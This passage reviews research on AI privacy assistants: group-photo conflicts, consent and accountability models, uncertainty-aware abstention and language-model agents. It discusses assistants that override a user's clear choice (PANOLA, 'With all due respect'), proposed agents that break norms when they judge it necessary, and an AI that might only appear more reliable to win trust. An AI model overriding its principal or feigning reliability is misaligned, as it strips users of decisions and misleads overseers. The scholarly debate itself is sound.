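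Another objection is that Bob is the principal, and an assistant that refuses his instructions undermines his autonomy by replacing his judgment with other people's habits. One reply is that PANOLA adapts to its user, so a well-informed Bob should meet less interference, but the assistant then has to decide whether Bob is well informed. Another reply might draw on an assistant that Gönül Aycı developed with Yolum, which estimates its own uncertainty and hands doubtful cases back to the user. Yolum reports that it makes far fewer mistakes this way. However, it hands back cases where it is uncertain whether Bob would find a photo private, while the dispute over overriding is about cases where his preference is clear and the assistant judges the choice unwise.

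For a photo of Bob alone, a warning seems enough. Yolum's assistants can already give one, and it would inform a careless Bob but leave the decision to him. The party photo is different because of premise 5. Alice stands to lose something too, so the assistant can refuse to post it for Bob in order to protect her, without claiming to know his interests better than he does, but it first needs to know that she would mind.

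### Guessing what other people want

In *Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind* (2025), Erdogan, Aydın, Yolum and their colleagues give assistants a simple version of theory of mind, the human ability to reason about what others believe and want. They began with a study in which 40 people played a game about sharing group pictures. Each player took selfies that imitated emojis and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to share each one. The game then placed a selfie in a grid with three other people's pictures, and the player bid for or against sharing the whole grid. After seeing the others' choices, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the player could revise the decision and the bid.

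Across 640 rounds, players changed their decision 52 times after seeing what the others had chosen. In 36 of those cases, they had wanted to share but gave way to players who did not. Players kept their decision and raised their bids 79 times, and in 48 of those cases they were defending a refusal to share. Players thus gave way more readily to others who wanted privacy than to others who wanted to share.

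The assistants represent all this with numbers. Each has a rating from 1 to 5 for how willing its user is to share each type of picture, and another for how willing it assumes other people are. At first it assumes that everyone else is like its user. The learning versions replace this assumption with a probability q that others will share a given type of picture, and they update it after each decision they observe:

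- q′ = (1 − α)q + α if the other person chose to share
- q′ = (1 − α)q if the other person chose not to share

A single refusal lowers q from 0.5 to 0.45 when α is 0.1, as in the experiment. The model does not record the reason for a refusal. Bob's assistant can learn that people dislike posting party photos, but not that Alice is worried about two colleagues, so it cannot find the obvious compromise of hiding the photo from those two.

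Erdogan and colleagues compared four strategies for an assistant. In the first three, it ignored other people's wishes, conformed to the majority it expected, or pushed harder for its user's preference when it expected opposition. The fourth copied the players' tendency to favour privacy. The assistant gave way if its user wanted to share and it expected the majority to refuse, but raised its bid if its user wanted privacy and it expected the majority to share. Each assistant played 1,000 rounds against three simple opponents, and the researchers averaged the results of ten simulations. They counted a violation when the group shared a picture that someone wanted to withhold.

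| Strategy | Violations of own user's privacy | The same, with learning | Rounds that violated another's privacy | The same, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore others | 190.1 | – | 364.9 | – |
| Conform to majority | 249.4 | 245.8 | 375.6 | 368.1 |
| Push own preference | 134.9 | 105.9 | 361.6 | 375.0 |
| Favour privacy | 144.0 | 110.3 | 273.8 | 225.0 |

When the assistant favoured privacy and used learning, there were 42% fewer violations of the user's own privacy and 38% fewer rounds that violated somebody else's than when it ignored others. Learning also helped the conforming assistant predict better, raising the number of rounds in which it matched the group's decision from 627.5 to 868.4, but this hardly changed the number of violations.

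These figures leave out what Bob loses when his photo stays offline. An assistant that bid the maximum against every picture would cause few violations but be useless to anyone who likes posting. The 2018 experiment had the opposite bias, because it scored every unposted photo zero. We can't use either measure to judge how much of Bob's wish is worth giving up for Alice's privacy.

How well the privacy-favouring strategy protects Alice also depends on who else is in the photo. If it shows only her and Bob, Bob's assistant gives way as soon as it predicts that she will refuse. If it shows Bob, Alice and two others, and the assistant predicts that those two will be happy to share, it votes to share, although with a low bid. Alice then depends on her own assistant to outbid the group. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the assistant uses one model for everybody else.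 A lone objector has little effect on an average, and they plan to give each person a separate model.

### Asking Alice

Alice has not agreed to anything, however good the estimate is. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) discusses almost the same case, in which an agent posts a picture of its user with her friends. He argues that the agent should make sure the friends consent, meaning that they give permission for an act that affects them. More generally, anyone an action might harm should ideally consent to it.

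For Singh, valid consent has to be visible and free, and the person giving it needs true beliefs and the capacity to decide. If Alice agreed late at the party, after several drinks, she might lack that capacity. Her consent would also be invalid if Bob told her that only friends would see the photo and then posted it publicly, because she would have agreed on a false belief. If Bob is her manager, his power over her might invalidate it too. Singh's view differs from the consent that websites collect, which follows the doctrine of notice and choice. Under that doctrine, which goes back to the privacy scholar Alan Westin in 1967, websites tell people what they will do with their information and then ask them to agree. People accept because the terms are complicated and they cannot negotiate.

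Singh's paper sets out a research programme without a formal model. Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, again with Yolum among them, supply one. They define consent as an action that removes the consequences of infringing a norm that protects what belongs to somebody, for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. Their notation for a single consent is

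⟨giver, receiver, norms, stated goal, action⟩

In the party photo example, Alice is the giver of consent and Bob is the receiver. The action is posting the photo, and the stated goal might be to let their friends see it. The norms usually include an authorisation, which allows Bob to post under certain conditions, and a commitment by Bob to achieve the stated goal if he posts. Alice can add a prohibition, for example on showing the photo to her colleagues. Changing any of these parts requires new consent, so Alice's consent to sharing the photo with friends does not cover sharing it publicly.

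Apeiron and colleagues give algorithms for using this model. Bob's assistant first checks who owns the photo and whether it already has permission. If it needs permission, it states a goal and negotiates. If the negotiation fails, Bob may not post. If it succeeds, the consent becomes active, and the system monitors whether the permission expires unused, either side withdraws, Bob breaks a norm, or he fulfils all the norms. The algorithms don't specify the form of the negotiation, so the assistants could bargain over the audience as Keküllüoğlu and colleagues propose. Unlike in that proposal, Alice could end the bargaining by refusing, and posting the photo anyway would be a violation.

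Apeiron and colleagues tested the model on nine scenarios based on a real incident, in which Facebook allegedly stored biometric data from users' photos without their consent, in breach of Illinois law. In the model, a user permits Facebook to scan a photo to suggest a tag. That permission does not cover storing biometric data, so the storage counts as a violation. The scenarios show that the definitions can describe such cases, but Apeiron and colleagues did not run the model in a working system or try it with users. A master's thesis at Utrecht, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, evaluates the model in agent-based simulations.

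The party photo exposes a gap in the model, which allows each resource only one owner. If the photo belongs to Bob, then under the algorithm he needs nobody's permission, and Alice has no say. If it belongs to Alice, Bob has no say over a photo he took. One could treat Alice's likeness as a separate resource that belongs to her, but an action in the model can name only one resource, so posting would have to be split into two actions. Apeiron and colleagues list group ownership as future work.

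Alice may also change her mind after Bob posts the photo. Once he has fulfilled every norm, the model marks the consent as honoured and closes it, so she has nothing left to withdraw, even though the photo is still online. She could prepare for this by negotiating a further commitment in advance, C(Bob, Alice, Alice asks for removal, photo removed), but it would not recover copies that strangers had already made.

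Consent protects a lone objector better than bidding or prediction does, because the objection holds no matter how many others want the photo online or how much they would bid. But it also lets one person block a photo of twenty people, and somebody has to ask all of them. Singh wants consent to be explicit without becoming tedious, but leaves the method to future research.

### Changing the norms, or the people

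If a group has the same quarrel after every party, it may need a different norm. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting both norms and values until they align. Singh is a coauthor of the paper, but Yolum is not. The organisation that runs the system can revise its norms. If many users complain about a norm that lets the uploader decide, the organisation can require uploaders to ask first. Members can also reconsider their values. Bob may come to care more about his friends' privacy, or Alice may come to care less about her own.

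The proposal is a research agenda with six challenges and no experiment. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures of misalignment that combine signs such as repeated violations, open disputes and a sense of unfairness. These measures should distinguish people who have accepted a norm from people who obey it for fear of punishment. They also want to find two tipping points, one where changes in values force norms to change and another where a successful norm changes what people value.

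They write that near-perfect agreement, or near-equilibrium, can be enough, and that disobedience may even be desirable. They also want agents to consult their principals where necessary when reconsidering values, to avoid undermining autonomy or pluralism. Alice is still at risk, however, because measured alignment would rise if the network adopted a norm that protected her, but also if she got used to the photos or left the network. A system that optimised the measure would therefore need a record of who had left and whose values had changed under pressure.

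## Who answers for what an agent does

Bargaining, prediction and consent all happen before a photo goes online. If Alice later loses her job over the photo, she needs to know who has to explain what happened. Amit Chopra of Lancaster University and Munindar Singh have a model of accountability that addresses this question. Yolum did not create the model, but she helped to develop the directed norms it builds on.

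### Who may demand an explanation

Chopra and Singh, in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* (2021), define accountability as the standing of one principal, the account-taker, to call on another, the account-giver, to explain its actions. This standing comes from a legitimate expectation about how the account-giver will behave. A patient, for example, expects a hospital to keep her records private. If they leak, she can demand an explanation and possibly a remedy, even if nothing can fully undo the harm.

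Only a legitimate expectation gives someone this standing. People who meet regularly may expect whoever leaves last to switch off the lights, but nobody has to answer for leaving them on until the group makes switching them off a rule. Chopra and Singh use the term "Org" for a body that makes expectations legitimate. An Org can also hear complaints, expel members or pass a complaint to an Org with wider scope.

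In a commitment, the debtor is the account-giver and the creditor is the account-taker. The Org has the same function as the group in Singh's 1999 notation, which Yolum and Singh left out. Chopra and Singh also cover other kinds of norms.

| Kind of requirement | Hospital example | Who answers if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to act | Emergency will send the ward a report on each patient it transfers | Emergency |
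| Commitment to the truth of a claim | A nurse who calls a Code Blue claims that a patient's heart has stopped | The nurse |
| Prohibition | The hospital may not show a patient's record to outsiders | The hospital |
| Authorisation | The ward allows Emergency to upload reports to its system | The ward, if Emergency cannot upload them |
| Power | A radiologist empowers a junior colleague to issue diagnoses | The radiologist, if those diagnoses have no effect |

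Suppose that a hospital uses a software agent to answer enquiries, and the agent tells a patient's employer her diagnosis. Written like the commitments above, the requirement is

Prohibition(Hospital, Patient, patient has not consented, hospital discloses diagnosis to employer)

The hospital is the account-giver and the patient is the account-taker. The condition and the forbidden result are both true, so the hospital has violated the prohibition and the patient can call on it to explain. The agent does not appear in the requirement because it is not a principal. Chopra and Singh hold that a principal is accountable for whatever software seems to do. If another firm supplied the agent, the hospital may have its own claim, such as C(Supplier, Hospital, agent receives a request for a record, agent checks consent), but the patient doesn't need to know that the supplier exists.

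But she does need to know about the disclosure. Chopra and Singh hold that both parties should be able to observe whatever a requirement mentions, and a patient may never hear what an agent told her employer. To fix this, the hospital could also commit to notifying her of every disclosure.

Chopra and Singh apply the model to a published study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. The hospital's records software did not alert nurses when a physician ordered a transfer, so the nurses had to keep checking for orders. In the revised design, the department that runs the software commits to the hospital that it will send the alerts. Chopra and Singh concede that such commitments do not force anyone to comply. They worked out the design on paper and did not try it in the hospital.

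### Logs, penalties and blame

Chopra and Singh (2018) argue in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* that the ability to trace actions, which computer scientists have often treated as accountability, is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A patient can hold a hospital to account for a leak even if nobody can trace the attacker. An employee who gets a colleague to open a record for her is accountable for the norms she violated, even though a perfect log shows only the colleague.

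Accountability also differs from a penalty. Suppose a nurse may not give a controlled drug without a prescription and loses his bonus if he breaks this rule. He would have to account for breaking it even if he did so to save a dying patient and was praised for it. If only the penalty mattered, he could give up the bonus and owe nobody an explanation.

Chopra and Singh adapt an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to show how accountability differs from blame. A lender's algorithm uses no criterion related to race, yet it increasingly rejects black applicants. A regulator calls the lender to account and clears it after finding that it neither foresaw the result nor acted negligently, so the lender was accountable but not to blame. The regulator can then change the norms, for instance by requiring lenders to report outcomes every quarter. That helps later applicants, but the other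 norms in force determine whether those already rejected receive more than an explanation.

### Yolum's case for trust

In her inaugural lecture, Yolum lists bias, unfairness and lack of accountability among AI's failures. But she calls it unrealistic to demand that AI be accountable, transparent, fair, explainable and ethical all at once. She argues that people accept opaque institutions, unethical people and an unfair world, so they are holding AI to a standard they apply to nothing else. She prefers to take parts of these properties and aim for AI that people can trust. She uses "trust" to mean taking a risk for the sake of a benefit, without a guarantee.

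In her keynote *Operationalizing Trust for Human-AI Collaboration*, Yolum (2025) grants that accountability, transparency and fairness are important, but objects that they do not specify how AI should behave when it deals with people.

The comparison with institutions works less well for accountability than for the other properties. People may put up with a hospital whose workings they can't see partly because they can complain when it harms them. Chopra and Singh treat accountability as a relation between principals, so asking for it doesn't give engineers another property to build into the software.

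Yolum describes trustworthy behaviour through five phrases that an AI system should be able to use:

- "I don't know" requires the system to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, and then to stop and hand the decision back.
- "Here is why" requires an explanation that the user can follow. One of Yolum's assistants does this by naming the topics in a picture that make it seem private or public, and people who took part in experiments found these descriptions useful.
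- "I got this" requires the system to know its task and the norms of the situation well enough to act without instructions.
- "Fair enough" requires the system to give way to other people's choices, as Bob's assistant might over the party photo.
- "With all due respect" requires the system to refuse a harmful or inappropriate request, as when PANOLA overrides its user.

In Utrecht University's report on the lecture, *“I don’t know,” says the trustworthy algorithm* (2024), Yolum calls "I got this" controversial because the system may do something nobody explicitly requested. It also conflicts with "I don't know", which gives back to the user the decision that "I got this" takes away. A system needs some measure of its own uncertainty to choose between them.

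### How well an assistant knows its limits

Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions*, with Yolum among the authors, built such a measure into an assistant called PURE. For each picture, a neural network produces one number for the evidence that the picture is private and another for the evidence that it is public. Adding one to each gives α and β, and then

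- probability that the picture is private = α / (α + β)
- uncertainty = 2 / (α + β)

With no evidence, α and β are both 1 and the uncertainty is 1. With 8 units of evidence for "private" and none for "public", the uncertainty is 0.2 and the probability of "private" is 0.9. The user sets a threshold, and PURE hands back any picture whose uncertainty is above it.

This formula measures how little evidence there is and ignores whether the evidence conflicts. Four units of evidence on each side also give an uncertainty of 0.2, although the probability is only 0.5. Yet one of Yolum's examples of a doubtful case is a picture with conflicting signs, such as a baby photographed outdoors. Training partly addresses this by penalising evidence for the wrong label, which tends to raise the uncertainty for pictures the network misclassifies.

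Aycı and colleagues trained PURE on about 27,000 Flickr pictures and tested it on 5,000 others. The first two columns below give their results. The other two are calculated from those results, assuming the user decides every returned picture correctly.

| Pictures handed back | Error rate on the rest | Errors per 100 pictures | Returned pictures that PURE would have got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 11 | – |
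| 10% | 8% | about 7 | about 4 of 10 |
| 25% | 5% | about 4 | about 7 of 25 |
| 50% | 3% | about 2 | about 10 of 50 |
| 75% | 1% | under 1 | about 11 of 75 |

Returning a quarter of the pictures to the user removes about two thirds of PURE's errors. But PURE would have judged about 18 of every 25 returned pictures correctly, so the user does a good deal of unnecessary work. Aycı and colleagues' figures therefore do not support their conclusion that PURE would have misjudged most of the pictures it finds uncertain.

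Personal data reduces that work. With the threshold at 0.7, PURE handed back 30% to 34% of pictures for the three people who had labelled the most. It handed back 19% to 22% after further training on each person's own labels, and 27% to 34% after the same training on other people's labels.

Outside viewers, not the owners, had labelled the pictures used in the test, and a single vote for "private" made a picture count as private. PURE also ignores who will see a picture, so it cannot represent a user who would show it to a friend but not to a colleague.

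### Language models that abstain

Yolum also made the broader claim to Utrecht University in 2024 that AI currently can't reflect on its own knowledge or assess whether it might be making a mistake. PURE already did something similar for pictures, so the claim makes more sense for AI in general use. In her lecture, she was more careful and referred to "most" current systems.

Research on language models supports her view of how they behave. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on 20 datasets that include questions with no answer as posed, such as a maths problem that lacks a necessary figure. Even the best models struggled on most of the datasets, and larger models were no better at abstaining, or declining to answer. Extra training in reasoning made models' answers more accurate but made the models worse at abstaining. A carefully written system prompt,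 the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, helped.

But "unable" seems too strong. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to abstain on the latter. Developers can also train models to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer "I don't know" and was evaluated on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable.

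These studies cover only part of what Yolum asks for. AbstentionBench tests whether a model detects that a question has no answer as posed, whereas a privacy assistant more often lacks an answer that the user has.

### The person who took no risk

Suppose the hospital's agent has all five abilities and still discloses the diagnosis. It was confident in a wrong decision, as PURE sometimes is when it classifies a picture without referring it to the user. On Yolum's definition, trusting the agent meant taking a risk for a benefit. The hospital chose to take that risk and benefited from quicker enquiries, but the patient bears the loss.

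The phrases could have protected the patient before the disclosure. "I don't know" might have led the agent to pass the request to a member of staff, and "With all due respect" might have led it to refuse the employer. After the disclosure, "Here is why" comes closest to what she needs, but Yolum describes it as an explanation for the system's user and, when needed, for other AI systems. The patient is neither, and the five phrases don't give her a right to an explanation or determine who owes her one.

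In Yolum's defence, most patients would probably prefer fewer disclosures to better explanations afterwards. The phrases also help accountability, because a hospital has little to tell the patient if its agent can't give reasons. Chopra and Singh expect accountability to produce trust. A patient may lose trust in a physician who misses an appointment, then trust him more on learning that he was treating an emergency. The two approaches are compatible if the hospital is accountable to the patient and the agent's reasons help it explain what happened.

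They fit less well if the software is supposed to answer for itself. In the Utrecht University interview *AI as a reliable companion*, Yolum calls for AI that "answers for the result". She may only mean that a system should assess the consequences of its actions, which she also asks for there. Taken literally, the idea would let the hospital send the patient to a program that can't compensate her or lose its position.

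In her lecture, Yolum also raises the possibility that an AI system might detect when a person does not trust it enough and change its behaviour to create trust. It could become more reliable or only appear more reliable. People outside the interaction would have trouble telling the difference, which is another reason for them to have someone to hold accountable.

### What happens after the demand

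In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) criticize Chopra and Singh, arguing that norms and commitments matter but are "insufficient" for accountability. Drawing on public administration research, they divide the accountability process into three phases: the account-giver supplies information, the two sides debate it, and the account-taker reaches a judgment. Possible remedies include correcting the service, compensation, a sanction and a guarantee that the failure will not happen again. The patient could thus question the hospital's first explanation and then seek compensation, and the rejected loan applicants could do the same in their case.

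In their fictional example, robots bring relief after an earthquake. A delivery robot runs into an uncharted hazard, and wounded people get worse because of the delay. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot explains that a norm allowed this only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour and postpones maintenance to fit in more mapping flights. Several drones then break down as a result, and the operator's supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician. The robot had followed a clear norm, but the first inquiry revealed that the norm was a poor one, and a second inquiry was needed to correct the operator's remedy.

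The disagreement with Chopra and Singh is narrower than it looks. Cranefield and Oren cite Chopra and Singh's papers from 2014 and 2016. In the 2021 article, Chopra and Singh agree that agents benefit from being able to explain themselves and argue, and they allow separate requirements for sanctions. Cranefield and Oren add a description of how the exchange would proceed, with software agents themselves giving and demanding accounts. But in their story people make the judgments, and one person answers to another for the drones.

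They present a research agenda without a working system, and some of the open problems would affect the patient directly. An agent has to record enough to explain a disclosure later, but that record may contain private information about her and other people. She also has to decide whether an inquiry is worth the time and money. If every inquiry ends with a new approval step, the hospital may become slower without becoming safer.

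### Agents built on language models

In the summer of 2025, Yolum, Chopra and Singh took part in a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, reports the results. In her abstract, Yolum argues that the vocabulary for sociotechnical systems comes from individual AI systems and therefore misses the effect of skills such as empathy and self-reflection. She asks how researchers could build and measure these skills.

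Yolum, Chopra, Singh and seven others also formed a group on "Social Agentic Systems". They concluded that agents based on language models "demonstrate no form of social awareness". Their example is a trip to Dagstuhl. Yolum's university requires her to take the train for distances under 700 km, and she has agreed to share a taxi with a Brazilian colleague. Her train is late, and the taxi service closes at 20:00. A suitable agent would consider whether getting to the meeting justifies breaking the train rule, and might ask the taxi firm to stay open a little later. The group proposes agents that represent norms, values and commitments explicitly, can break a norm when necessary, and can negotiate exceptions with one another.

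They also discuss Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a refund that company policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. The group suggests storing commitments in a database, so that a language model can check them before it makes or breaks one. A similar database of consents could stop a model from passing on certain information. In the hospital example, it could block the message to the employer unless the patient had consented. The group adds that formal languages for norms remain useful for accountability even when people talk to agents in ordinary language, because they make it possible to check what a norm requires.

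The group's claim of "no form" of social awareness was too strong, or has become so. The group cited GPT-4-era models' scores on general tasks, not tests of social behaviour. In the 2026 workplace benchmark described earlier, one newer model working as a single agent withheld almost all personal facts unrelated to its task, though it did much worse with private details attached to facts it needed. The group's design is untested, and its members point out that it is difficult to evaluate because, when an agent behaves appropriately, the norm checker may have corrected the language model or the model may have got it right unaided.

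### Who should control AI

Yolum sees problems that better software alone will not solve. She observes that drivers need a licence and learn what can go wrong with a car, while people use AI without any training and rely on it blindly. She also blames the companies that build AI. In the interview with Utrecht University, she says that Big Tech wants to make as much money as possible, for instance by replacing employees, and so builds machines that answer as fast as they can. She wants governments to take AI over from these companies, with a right to AI modelled on the right to education and a Ministry for AI as a start.

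Yolum is also concerned about who funds research. She told Utrecht University that most computer science funding comes from industry, and that companies that want to collect data see little profit in helping people protect it. She hopes for more public funding.

Public control would remove the profit motive she objects to, but it would not by itself give an injured person anyone to hold to account. Her lecture mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused many parents with immigrant backgrounds of fraud, allegedly with the help of an AI system. The government was the principal behind that software. If a ministry ran the AI and also judged complaints about it, those parents would have to seek an explanation from the body that had harmed them. Chopra and Singh's model allows for this case, because an Org can owe accounts to its own members and a complaint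 can go to an Org with wider scope, such as a court the ministry does not control.
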